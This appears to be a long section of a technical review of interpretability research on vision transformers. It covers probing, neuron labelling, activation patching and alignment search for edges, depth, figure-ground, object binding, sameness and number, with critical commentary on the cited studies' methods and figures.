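A convolutional network more or less has to detect small patterns before large ones, because each filter in its early layers covers only a few pixels. In a vision transformer, attention in the first block can move information between any two patches, so ViT-B/16 could in principle compare opposite corners of a photograph at layer 1 of 12. Transformers seem to use some of this freedom. According to Sanghavi, Raghu and colleagues found in 2021 that transformers take in information from the whole image at earlier layers than convolutional networks do. Raghu's group probed for image categories, but not for properties such as edges or distance. Researchers who have since looked for such properties mostly find that simple ones still come first, though by a smaller margin than some of those researchers claim.

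### Boundaries and distance

Sanghavi froze a ViT-B/16 trained to classify photographs into about 21,000 categories, then trained linear probes on its patch tokens at the input and after each block. The network's training had included no edge or distance labels. One set of probes predicted whether a patch contained a boundary, using BSDS500, which has 500 photographs on which several people had drawn contours. A patch counted as positive if any of its 256 pixels lay on a contour that most annotators agreed on. About a third of patches were positive. The other set of probes predicted the average distance from the camera to what the patch showed, using indoor photographs from NYU Depth V2 (675 for training and 654 for testing). Sanghavi repeated both experiments on an untrained ViT-B/16 with random weights.

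The boundary scores in the table are average precision. Precision is the share of flagged patches that contain a boundary, and average precision summarises it over every threshold for flagging. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.34, the share of patches in the test photographs that contain a boundary. The distance scores are average errors in metres, so lower is better. A dash marks a value that Sanghavi does not tabulate.

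| Layer | Boundaries, trained | Boundaries, random weights | Distance error, trained | Distance error, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.127 m | 1.195 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 1.076 m | – |
| 4 | – | – | 0.887 m | 1.112 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 m | 1.111 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 m | 1.094 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 m | 1.122 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.992 m | 1.091 m |

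At layer 0, before patches exchange any information, a boundary probe does barely better on the trained network than on the random one. Three blocks later, the trained network leads by 0.22. Sanghavi describes the random baseline as flat at about 0.60, but it climbs there from 0.392 over the same three blocks, so mixing information between patches evidently helps a boundary probe even in an untrained network. By layer 12 the trained network's lead has shrunk to 0.024, presumably because the last blocks specialise in telling categories apart.

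The untrained network's distance error is about 1.1 metres, which is lower than the error from always guessing the average, probably because of the position code. Sanghavi reports that the trained network improves on a baseline of 1.07 metres by 23%, but his figures work out to 18%.

His central finding is that linear probes read boundaries best at layer 5 and distance best later, at layer 8. The table doesn't support the second peak. The distance error is the same at both layers, and a second measure that penalises large errors more heavily differs between them by 2 millimetres. The order also doesn't hold when he replaces the linear probes with small neural networks, although he says it does. Those networks read boundaries best at layers 6 and 7 and distance best at layer 6.

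The two curves still rise at different speeds. By layer 3, the boundary probe has made 96% of its total improvement over layer 0, while the distance probe has made 20%. By layer 4, the distance probe has made 95%. Boundaries therefore become readable first, but the lag is closer to one layer than to three. This comparison is loose because the two curves come from different photographs and different kinds of score.

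### Removing the distance direction

Sanghavi then removed the component along the distance probe's direction from every patch token and tested the same probe on the result. The probe's error rose by between 49% and 165%, depending on the layer.

This is close to circular. The probe computes w·h + b, so projecting out w makes it output b for every patch, whether or not the network uses distance. The size of the increase then depends on how far b is from the true distances. Sanghavi suggests that the small increase at layer 6 (49%, against 162% at layer 5) may mean that distance is spread over several directions there, but a value of b nearer the typical distance would produce the same result.

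Sanghavi offers two replies. First, he reports a control in which removing random directions changed the error by less than 1%, though his own figures come to about 9% at layer 0 and 2% at layer 6. But a random direction in 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to w, so removing it barely changes w·h, whether the network stores distance in one direction or fifty. Second, he argues that removing the component gradually makes the error grow smoothly, whereas an arbitrary direction would have given erratic results. But removing a fraction α of the component changes the prediction to (1 − α)(w·h) + b, which moves steadily towards b as α increases, for any w. As Sanghavi concedes, neither reply shows that the model uses distance to classify. Training a fresh probe after the removal would have been more informative, because it could have shown whether distance was still readable along another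 direction.

Sanghavi's patching experiment is better, because the network does some computation between the intervention and the measurement. He took 20 pairs of images that differed greatly in distance. At a given layer, he replaced only the distance component of one image's tokens with the other's, ran the remaining blocks, and measured how far the distance probes at later layers moved towards the second image. A change at layer 1 had 12% of its full effect at layer 2 and under 1% at layer 12. A change at layer 8 had 76% of its full effect at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12.

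He concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer instead of just carrying it forward. He may be right, but the result could have a simpler explanation, which is that each layer's probe has its own direction. If the directions at layers 8 and 9 differ, the later probe will miss part of the inserted change even when all of it is still present in the residual stream. If the two probes are equally sensitive, an angle of 40 degrees between them would by itself cut the measured effect to 77%. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the angles between the probes.

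On either account, the patch changes later activations in a way that distance probes there can detect. Sanghavi never measured the category scores, so we don't know whether the patch changes the model's output. A classifier might represent distance because distance helps it recognise objects, or only as a by-product of something else that helps.

### From colours to objects

Network Dissection, described in the previous section, requires images in which people have labelled the concepts. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) uses a successor, CLIP-Dissect, which doesn't need those labels and works in three steps.

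1. CLIP, the model that matches images with text, scores 113,305 images against each of 20,000 common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researcher records how strongly each neuron responds to each one.
3. The neuron receives the word that best fits the images it responds to most strongly.

The score in the third step is log E[p(c|B)] − λ log p(c), where c is the word, B is the set of strongly activating images and λ is a constant. The second term penalises words that fit nearly every image, such as "picture", which might otherwise score highest for every set.

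Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the 768 feedforward output neurons in each block of four 12-block transformers: a supervised one trained on ImageNet-21k, DINOv2, CLIP and the masked autoencoder MAE. They kept only the neurons whose label fitted better than the average for their block, which left an average of 310 to 330 per block. Two chatbots sorted the resulting 1,450 words into categories such as colours, textures, objects and natural things, with humans checking their work.

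Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures were common in early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants became dominant late. The labels also became more varied, from fewer than 100 different labels in early layers to roughly twice as many in late ones. In the first layer of the supervised model, 19 neurons had the label "green", while a label in a late layer usually belonged to one or two neurons. ResNet50, the convolutional classifier, showed the same progression, with more neurons for textures in the middle of the network, so the order doesn't depend on filters that see only a few pixels.

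The mix of neurons depended on the training objective. Nearly half of MAE's labelled neurons in the middle layers were for textures. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled neurons were for activities such as golf or cooking, which people often mention in captions.

The method discards more than half the neurons, including any that respond to several unrelated things. Single neurons are also a less natural unit here than in a convolutional network, because these 768 numbers go straight into the residual stream with no activation function applied to each one. The method could easily miss edge detectors, because a list of common words has no good name for an edge at a particular angle. The finding that colours come first is therefore compatible with Sanghavi's finding that boundaries become readable within three blocks.

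Dorszewski and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the transformers (all but MAE) on two narrower tasks, distinguishing 200 bird species and eight types of blood cell. Both tasks reduced the number of different labels in the late layers. After training on blood cells, the share of neurons for colours and textures grew, and the share for objects, living things and activities fell. Training on birds also increased the share for colours, but the category that includes birds grew only a little on average. Most of that growth came from CLIP, while DINOv2 and the supervised model hardly changed, probably because their neurons already distinguished animals well. DINOv2 changed least and was the most accurate on birds, at 87%, against 84% for the supervised model and 80% for CLIP. A monitor that relied on particular late neurons would need rechecking after fine-tuning, especially when the new images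 look nothing like the old ones.

Neuron labels show which categories a layer responds to, but not when an individual patch of a dog starts to carry the category "dog". A researcher can look for that point using the classifier's own output layer. This layer holds one vector per category and usually compares these vectors with the final CLS token, but a researcher can also compare them with a patch token at an earlier layer. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) calls the space of these vectors the "class embedding space". This method requires no further training, so there is no probe that could learn the task by itself. However, a low score at an early layer is ambiguous, because the patch may carry no category yet, or may carry it along directions that only later blocks convert into the form the output layer needs.

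### Separating figure from background

Psychologists call separating an object from its background figure-ground organisation. It doesn't require identifying the object, just as a driver can see where an unfamiliar obstacle ends and the road begins without knowing what the obstacle is. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether 25 transformers do this by shape or by more superficial cues. Linear probes learned to label patches as figure or background in photographs with one dominant object, and were then tested, without further training, on artificial images that removed one cue after another. The layer to probe in each network was chosen using a separate set of photographs, so the test results could not influence the choice.

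| Test images | Supervised ViT-B/16 | Best of the 25 models | Guessing from patch position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.2% | 98.2% | 79.8% |
| Same outlines, random textures or colours | 89.8% | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| Random shape surrounded by background | 86.5% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
| Convex region against concave region | 60.8% | 73.0% | 53.1% |

The last column shows how well a probe can do on photographs using only a patch's position, which helps because photographers put the subject near the centre. Replacing the textures doesn't remove this cue, or the cue of size. A rule that was given the outlines and picked the figure by area alone would get 94.4% on the retextured images, which is better than the supervised ViT-B/16. The third row is stronger evidence, because the area rule gets 66.0% there and position gets 72.1%, and the supervised model's probe beats both by a wide margin.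 It had never encountered these shapes, so it must be using something that generalises. Supervised models were still among the weakest of the 25, apart from a newer training recipe called DeiT III.

Convexity is a weaker cue. People tend to see the bulging side of a curved border as the figure, but the supervised model's probe classified that side as the figure only 60.8% of the time. A new probe trained directly on the convexity images reached 89.3%. So the model represents which side bulges, but mostly not along the direction that separates figure from background in photographs.

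On photographs, probe accuracy rose over the first few layers and peaked around the middle. Probes on early layers already did reasonably well on them, but performed at about chance on the artificial images. These probes had learned to detect some feature that happens to accompany foreground objects in photographs, possibly position or the colours of sky and grass. Any probing experiment in this field could have the same problem. Sanghavi tested his distance probes only on other indoor photographs, so they may also rely partly on superficial features.

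None of these experiments intervened on a network, but Arnold and Gröbner (2026) did in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*. They studied BEiT, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image rather than to classify it, choosing each patch from a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens. They drew 10,000 dart shapes (triangles with a notch cut into one side) and hid the notch in each. BEiT's predictions favored completing the triangle over continuing the visible edges to restore the notch.

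To find where this preference arose, they compared the activations at each layer with the output vectors for "figure" and "background" tokens. The preference stayed near zero until the last layer. But one early attention head pushed slightly towards the triangle from the start, and when they scaled its output to 0.3 of normal, BEiT restored the notch instead. The early head therefore influenced the outcome even though the readout could detect the preference only at the end, so an output-layer readout can leave it unclear where a preference arose.

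This is this section's most direct evidence that an internal part of a model affects its output. A count of how often other heads can do the same would make the evidence stronger. Arnold and Gröbner tried several heads at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and a search that wide may find an effective setting for more than one.

### Which patches belong to the same object

To count three cars in a scene, a network needs to represent which patches belong to the same car, as well as which belong to the background. Psychologists call this problem binding. (The next section covers whether two separate objects match each other.) In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether two patch tokens, x and y, come from the same object.

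A linear probe does poorly on this because "same" is not a weighted sum of its inputs, which is also why it failed on the two-pixel images at the start. Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, σ(xᵀWy + b), which multiplies features of one patch by features of the other and turns the result into a probability. Attention compares patches with the same kind of product, so a later block could in principle use whatever this probe finds. The researchers tested the probe on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined every object. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

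| Model | Best accuracy | Position of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 39% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 65% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 78% |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 13% |

All four models have 24 blocks. MAE has nearly the same design as the others but scores close to the baseline, so Li and colleagues conclude that binding comes from the training objective. The supervised model's early peak would fit with its late layers specialising in the category of the whole image.

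MAE can, however, represent which patches belong together when that means following an outline. In a later paper, *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same kind of probe on artificial images that each contained two identical blobs of one colour, a few pixels apart. Similarity can't separate such blobs, and closeness helps only a little. A 12-block MAE reached 99.0%, the best of the seven models tested. MAE seems to lack a way to join the varied parts of an object in a photograph, such as a car's tyres and windscreen.

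The probe on the supervised ViT-B/16 reached 95.5% on intact blobs. When Tartaglini and Lepori broke up the outline by rotating or shuffling the patches, it scored up to 84.7%, against a baseline of 50.1%. About 11 points of the original score therefore depended on a continuous outline. The probes did best at around layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero), far earlier than Li and colleagues found with photographs, though their model was larger.

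Accuracy on photographs conceals a limit, too. Two patches of one object are usually near each other, so a probe can score well just by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answers change with the separation d between patches of the same object, and found that the probability of "same" follows

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c.

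The probability that the probe gives to same-object pairs falls with distance over a length λ and then levels out at c. For DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of everyday scenes, it fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. In ADE20K, probes recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 patches or more. The patches of a large object are therefore bound together rather loosely, if at all. Singal interprets the floor c as a part of the signal that depends on category but not on distance. This interpretation is hard to judge without the probability that the same probe gives to equally distant patches of different objects.

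Singal also found that probes confuse two objects of the same category more often than two of different categories. In DINOv2 the gap was 13.5 points at about the middle layer and 4.0 at the last. This seems to conflict with a claim by Li and colleagues, who built a test image with three red cars and a red boat. They saw DINOv2 separate the cars in its middle layers, then increasingly group them together towards the output. The question is open because they used one image and Singal probed only four layers. Singal did not test a supervised transformer.

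Two of these groups intervened on their models. Tartaglini and Lepori first looked for attention heads that follow outlines. They slid one patch of a blob's edge out of alignment and back, and measured how much attention it received from neighbouring patches, compared with a version in which the patch was rotated. In the models trained on ImageNet, the heads most sensitive to alignment were concentrated in layers 1 and 2. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads before each probed layer with their average values. This usually lowered the binding probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, and by a larger margin than replacing random sets of heads did, at least at one layer per model. The test avoids the circularity of Sanghavi's ablation because the heads were chosen by their attention rather than by the probe. However, it measures only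 the probe's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the heads affect the model's answers. Tartaglini and Lepori call the result somewhat preliminary.

Li and colleagues ran a test closer to the model's own behaviour. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they took the part of each token that their probe reads, the binding part, and shuffled it among the patches of the image. They then trained a new readout to outline individual objects, and its overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The loss that DINOv2's training minimises rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing each patch's binding part with the average for its true object raised the overlap to 37.0%.

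The rise in the loss suggests that DINOv2 uses something in that part of the activations. It may not be binding, because Li and colleagues say they assume that the probe isolated binding from everything else about a patch. Shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of the tokens would show how much shuffling alone raises the loss. Li and colleagues also claim that binding guides attention, based on correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 between attention weights and the probe's scores, which are weak evidence for a causal claim. One could test whether a supervised transformer uses binding to classify by shuffling the same part of its tokens and counting how many of its category answers change.

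## Judging whether two objects are the same

No single patch of an image can show that two stars match, so a network has to combine information from separate places to answer "same" or "different". It also has to give the same answer for a pair of red stars as for a pair of blue crosses, even though the two pairs share neither colour nor outline. The two-pixel example was the smallest version of this problem. Lepori and colleagues studied a fuller version in vision transformers and found a layer where "same" can be read out and where changing it changes the model's answer. In later layers it can be read out just as well, but changing it no longer reliably changes the answer.

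### Two tasks

Lepori and colleagues combined 16 shapes with 16 colours to make 256 different objects. In the first task, discrimination, an image contains two objects, and the answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match. The colours contain noise that is new in every image, so comparing single pixels doesn't work. Each object sits inside a block of exactly four patches, so the researchers know which tokens belong to which object.

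In the second task, relational match-to-sample, an image contains two pairs of objects, and the model has to compare the pairs. If the objects are w, x, y and z, the correct answer is the truth value of

(w = x) = (y = z).

The model sees two pairs of objects and decides whether they show the same relation. The answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs, as with two red stars and two blue crosses, or within neither. If only one pair matches, the answer is "different". The model therefore has to judge each pair and then compare the judgments. Bees and ducklings can tell same from different, but children under six struggle to compare pairs in this way.

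Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned several 12-block transformers on 6,400 images per task. The CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97% accuracy on new images in both tasks. The experiments examined these models only after fine-tuning, so they can't show whether CLIP already represented sameness. The layer numbers below follow the researchers' convention of counting from zero, so layer 5 is the sixth of the twelve blocks.

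### Attention within objects, then between them

For each attention head, the researchers measured how much of the attention from an object's patches went to patches outside that object. In CLIP ViT-B/16, heads that attend within an object dominate the first half of the network, and heads that attend outside it dominate the second half. Attention within objects peaks at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaks at layer 6 in the discrimination task and at layer 5 in the harder task. In the harder task, attention between the two pairs peaks later still. A person writing a program for the task might put the steps in the same order.

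Lepori and colleagues call the two halves a perceptual stage and a relational stage. After layer 6, nearly all the attention from object patches goes to the blank background patches, which the researchers suspect the model uses as storage. But attention weights show only which patches a head reads from. The researchers had to change the activations to find out what the early layers prepare for the comparison.

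### Searching for shape and colour

Their tool, distributed alignment search, is activation patching in a rotated coordinate system. It works as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm that the model might be using. For discrimination, it extracts each object's shape and colour, compares the shapes, compares the colours, and answers "same" if both match.
2. Choose a variable in the algorithm, such as the colour of the first object, and collect pairs of images for which the algorithm predicts what swapping that variable should do to the answer.
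3. Run the model on both images. At one layer, rotate the two sets of activations, copy some of the rotated coordinates from the source image to the base image, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the model's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Test the finished swap on new pairs of images.

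In symbols, with R for the rotation and M for a matrix that selects the coordinates to copy,

h′ = h_base + RᵀMR(h_source − h_base).

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method and gave a small example of why the rotation is needed. Their network computes whether two inputs, x1 and x2, are both 1. Its hidden units are

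h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°, h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°,

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive. Suppose someone guesses that h1 stores the first input. On the input (0, 1), replacing h1 with its value from (1, 1) should then change the answer to "true". Instead the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer stays "false". Rotating the hidden units back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal x1 and x2 exactly. Swapping the first of these brings the total to 0.08, and the answer changes as predicted. The network did store the first input, but along a direction that matched neither unit.

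In the original method, researchers set by hand how many coordinates to copy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this choice with a learned mask. Lepori and colleagues likewise learned the mask together with the rotation, and penalized copying too many coordinates.

The colour swaps turn "different" into "same" by patching in a matching colour. The correct answer for the source image is also "different", so copying that answer would not produce "same". The swaps from "same" to "different" work the same way. During training, the researchers also shuffled the source object's four patches, so the search could succeed only if each patch carried the colour or shape of the whole object.

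In the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, the search found separate parts of the activations for shape and colour, so that changing one left the other intact. From layer 5 onwards in CLIP, swapping either property between object tokens worked no better than chance. By then, the model has presumably compared the objects or copied the relevant information to other tokens.

### Can the search create what it finds?

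Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the worry that the search is too expressive with a network of three hidden units. The network receives a number x, sets its hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs

0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x.

The first unit carries x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input, so only the third passes x to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output the network gives for an input of 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The patch produces it by using the difference in the first unit's value to activate the second.

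Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2, a language model. Patching one direction inside a feedforward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7% before the same removal and 127.5% after it (above 100%, the preference reverses on average). They conclude that patching the residual stream is less prone to this problem.

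Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the method. They apply the same removal test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is responsible for the output. Removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only 20% of the effect, so the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject a correct explanation. They also note that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure.

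Wu and colleagues are right that the test can reject good directions, but the original worry remains. The misleading direction in the toy network works for every input, so testing a swap on new examples wouldn't expose it.

As precautions, Lepori and colleagues patched the residual stream, tested on separate images, and ran a control in which they copied from the wrong object in the source image. The control didn't change answers more often than chance, so the successful swaps depended on information about a particular object. The design is weaker for the harder task. In about half the cases, a swap could have succeeded by copying the source image's overall answer. The researchers think this may explain why success there stays near 50% in later layers. None of these checks directly tests for a dormant pathway, so the evidence that the model normally uses these exact directions for shape and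 colour is good but not conclusive.

### A judgment that stays readable after layer 5

The harder task allows a test that doesn't involve alignment search. To solve it, the model should first judge each pair as "same" or "different". Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of CLIP ViT-B/16 to read this judgment from the pair's tokens, which gave them one direction for "same" and one for "different". They then added the "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair, or the "same" direction to those of a mismatched pair, and checked whether the model's final answer changed accordingly.

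The probe's accuracy reached its maximum at about layer 5 and stayed that high in all later layers. The intervention also worked best at layer 5, where it reliably changed the answer, but its success rate dropped steeply in later layers. The probe's results alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer layer 5 to layer 10.

As a control, the researchers added the direction that agreed with the pair's existing relation, for example the "same" direction for a matching pair. This had little effect at any layer, so disturbing the tokens with one of the probe's vectors isn't enough to change the answer. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length would have been another useful control.

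The result at layer 5 is also evidence that the model represents the relation itself and not only the two objects. Geiger and colleagues found that a language model that judged whether one word implied another seemed to represent that relation, but the representation split into the identities of the two words. A small network trained on the (w = x) = (y = z) task represented each equality in a form that didn't split this way. If CLIP's tokens held only the identities of the two objects, adding one fixed vector couldn't make all kinds of mismatched pairs match, because turning a blue cross into a red star requires a different change from turning a green circle into a yellow square.

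The attention patterns suggest why the intervention stops working after layer 5. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaks at layer 5, and attention between the pairs follows. Once later heads have copied the judgments elsewhere, the originals can remain in the residual stream of the object tokens without affecting anything.

The edit may have failed in later layers because the added vector was too small there, since activations in the residual stream often grow from layer to layer. Lepori and colleagues report trying vectors of half and double the size only on the DINO and ImageNet models, where neither helped much. The CLIP result shows where one particular edit works, which suggests but doesn't prove that the model no longer uses the judgment in the object tokens after that point. Either way, someone who wants to edit a model can't tell from a probe's accuracy which layer to edit.

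### How general the comparison is

A fully abstract comparison would work on any two things the model can represent. To test whether the model compares objects this way, Lepori and colleagues returned to the discrimination task and replaced the shape or colour part of both objects' activations with vectors that no real object had produced. The model should then treat that property as matching if both objects received the same vector, but not if they received different ones.

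The comparison worked well on sums of two real objects' vectors and somewhat less well on averages of two. The model had limited success when the researchers drew each coordinate separately from its normal range, and none when they used random vectors unrelated to that range. All the interventions worked best at layers 2 and 3, before the model compares the objects.

So the model hasn't just memorised which of the 256 objects match, but its comparison depends on inputs that resemble real shapes and colours. A representation can be abstract over the values in the training data and useless outside them. The product x1·x2 from the two-pixel example has a similar limit. It detects sameness perfectly when the pixels are −1 or +1, but it also equals +1 for pixels of 0.5 and 2, which differ.

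### Which training produces the two stages

Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiments on models that had been pretrained differently. They fine-tuned all the models in the table the same way, on all 256 objects. The last column gives the models' accuracy, without further training, on realistic computer-generated pictures of objects on a tabletop.

| Pretraining | Pretraining images | Two stages | Discrimination | Harder task | Realistic pictures |
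|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | yes | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | yes, less cleanly | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet classification | 14.2 million | loosely | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | no | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | no | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | – | no | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

The two stages evidently aren't necessary for good accuracy on these tasks, since MAE mixes attention within and between objects throughout the network and still beats the ImageNet model on both tasks. They also aren't sufficient for generalisation, since DINOv2 shows the two stages even on the realistic pictures, where its answers are no better than guessing.

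The stronger claim, that a single direction represents "same", holds only for CLIP and DINOv2. Adding the probe's direction worked much less well in the ImageNet, DINO and MAE models. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the objective, but comparing these models can't settle it, because CLIP and DINOv2 differ from the others in both data and objective.

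They also fine-tuned the models on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. Models in which shape and colour were easier to change separately did better on new combinations and on new shapes and colours. This fits the idea that separate representations help a model generalise, but the evidence is only a correlation across a handful of models that also differ in other ways.

A better test is to force a model to adopt the structure and see whether it improves. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on the 32 combinations with two extra losses. The disentanglement loss rewards the model for making shape readable from one half of each token and colour from the other half at layer 3. The pipeline loss rewards attention within objects at layers 3 to 5, between the objects of a pair at layers 6 and 7, and, for the harder task, between pairs at layers 8 and 9.

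| Task | Additional loss | New images | New shape-colour combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | none | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Discrimination | disentanglement | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Discrimination | pipeline | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Harder task | none | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Harder task | disentanglement | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Harder task | pipeline | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Harder task | both | 94.1% | 77.4% |

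Either loss alone was enough for discrimination, but the harder task needed both. With only the pipeline loss, the model reached 66.1% on its training images and stayed at chance on new ones, so it had only memorised some of the training images. A breakdown of the losses suggests which parts mattered, although it gives 91.4% for the full combination instead of 94.1%. Accuracy fell to 49.9% without the reward for attention between the objects of a pair, and to 50.1% without the disentanglement loss. Without the reward for attention within objects, the model still reached 87.7%.

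These results show that the two-stage structure can help a model learn the task from little data, but not that CLIP succeeds for the same reason. Even with both losses, the model did much worse on new combinations than CLIP, which reached 98.3%.

### A later test in vision-language models

In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar order in models that answer questions about images. In their version of the task, the model sees two sample images that share a pattern, such as small-large-small, and is given a nonsense name for the pattern. It then chooses which of two more images the name also fits. One shows the pattern with new objects, while the other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

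At each layer, the researchers measured how similar the activations for the four images were. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-9B, the samples were more similar to the image with the reused objects. After about 30% of the layers, or about 45% in the 4B version, they were more similar to the image with the same pattern. This agrees with Lepori and colleagues' finding that the properties of objects come first and relations later, although the Qwen models are of a different kind and were not fine-tuned on the task.

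Such similarities don't always predict a model's choice. In the smallest version, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the activations grouped the images by their objects at every layer, but the model chose the image with the reused objects only half the time, apparently because it tends to answer "A" whatever the images contain.

Minegishi and colleagues also intervened on individual attention heads. In Gemma-4-26B, which has 30 layers, the head that most strongly supported the relational answer was in layer 28, and the head that most strongly supported the object match was in layer 12. Setting the outputs of the three strongest relational heads to zero reduced the rate of relational answers from 100% to 50% across 60 judgments. With those heads still set to zero, the rate returned to 100% when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, so written reasoning must reach the answer in a way that doesn't depend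 on them.

They interpret the heads as parts of two competing circuits, one for objects and one for relations. If that fully explained the results, disabling the relational heads should let the object circuit determine the answer, and relational answers should fall well below 50%. Instead, they fell to exactly 50%, which would be expected if the heads carried the letter of the answer, "A" or "B". The patching experiment can't rule this out, because the two runs it combined had the images in opposite positions, so the correct letter also differed.

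Disabling the heads also hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, more than disabling three random heads did. Since the answers are grids, the heads probably do more than carry an answer letter. But the random heads could come from any layer, and some late heads may be important to many tasks. The early-then-late order therefore has better support than the claim that these particular heads compute relations.

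### Is three dots the same as three fingers?

Minegishi and colleagues ran a version of the task in which the sample images shared only the number of objects. GPT-5.4 chose the matching number 82.5% of the time and Gemma-4-26B only 57.0%, although both had scored almost perfectly on patterns of size and colour.

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) asked whether vision encoders represent number the same way across images that look nothing alike. They compared handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres in 46 models. For each kind of image, they matched pictures of "two" with the most similar pictures of "three" and subtracted the activations for "two" from those for "three". The average difference is the direction from two to three. They then measured the cosine of the angle between each individual difference and the average direction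 from the same kind of image or from another. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

The table gives the cosines for five models. Where two kinds of image appear, the two numbers use the directions from the first and second kind, respectively. A dash means the result was indistinguishable from a random baseline.

| Model | Within one kind of image | Dots and spheres | Digits and fingers |
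|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-L/16 | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.05, – | –, – |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 to 0.61 | 0.12, 0.11 | –, – |
| MAE | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.30, 0.34 | –, – |
| CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.29, 0.21 | 0.26, 0.23 |
| SigLIP | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.54, 0.49 | 0.39, 0.30 |

All 46 models had a detectable direction for the change from two to three within every kind of image, but only 46.9% of the comparisons between kinds showed a shared direction. For the change from dog to horse, 99.3% of the comparisons across photographs, sketches and other styles showed one. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the visual evidence, since a drawn horse and a photographed horse have similar outlines, while the digit 3 and three fingers do not.

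MAE shares a direction between dots and spheres, both collections of round things, but not between digits and fingers. Of the five models in the table, only CLIP and SigLIP link digits with fingers, and both learned from images paired with text. They may have learned the connection from captions, since people use the word "three" for both the digit 3 and three fingers. Even so, CLIP's cosines between kinds are well below those within each kind, so its representation of number is only partly shared.

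Across the 46 models, those with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to share them more between kinds. In models with a shared direction, a direction learned from one kind of image was better at telling two from three in another. But Sonthalia and colleagues examined only each model's final output and didn't intervene on it, so their results can't show at which layer a shared idea of "three" appears, or whether some models form one in the middle layers and lose it by the end.

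## Models trained to predict pixels

A network trained to output pixels can't discard the details that a classifier can, so its layers might hold little more than a copy of the image. Networks that compress a photograph and rebuild it come close to this. Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, uses one such network, and *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) reports that linear probes could hardly read ImageNet categories from that network's compressed code.

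Predicting pixels that a network hasn't received is a different task from reconstructing pixels that it has. A network can better continue a picture of half a dog if it represents that the picture shows a dog. Models trained to predict unseen pixels do form abstractions, but these are often easiest to read from layers well before the output.

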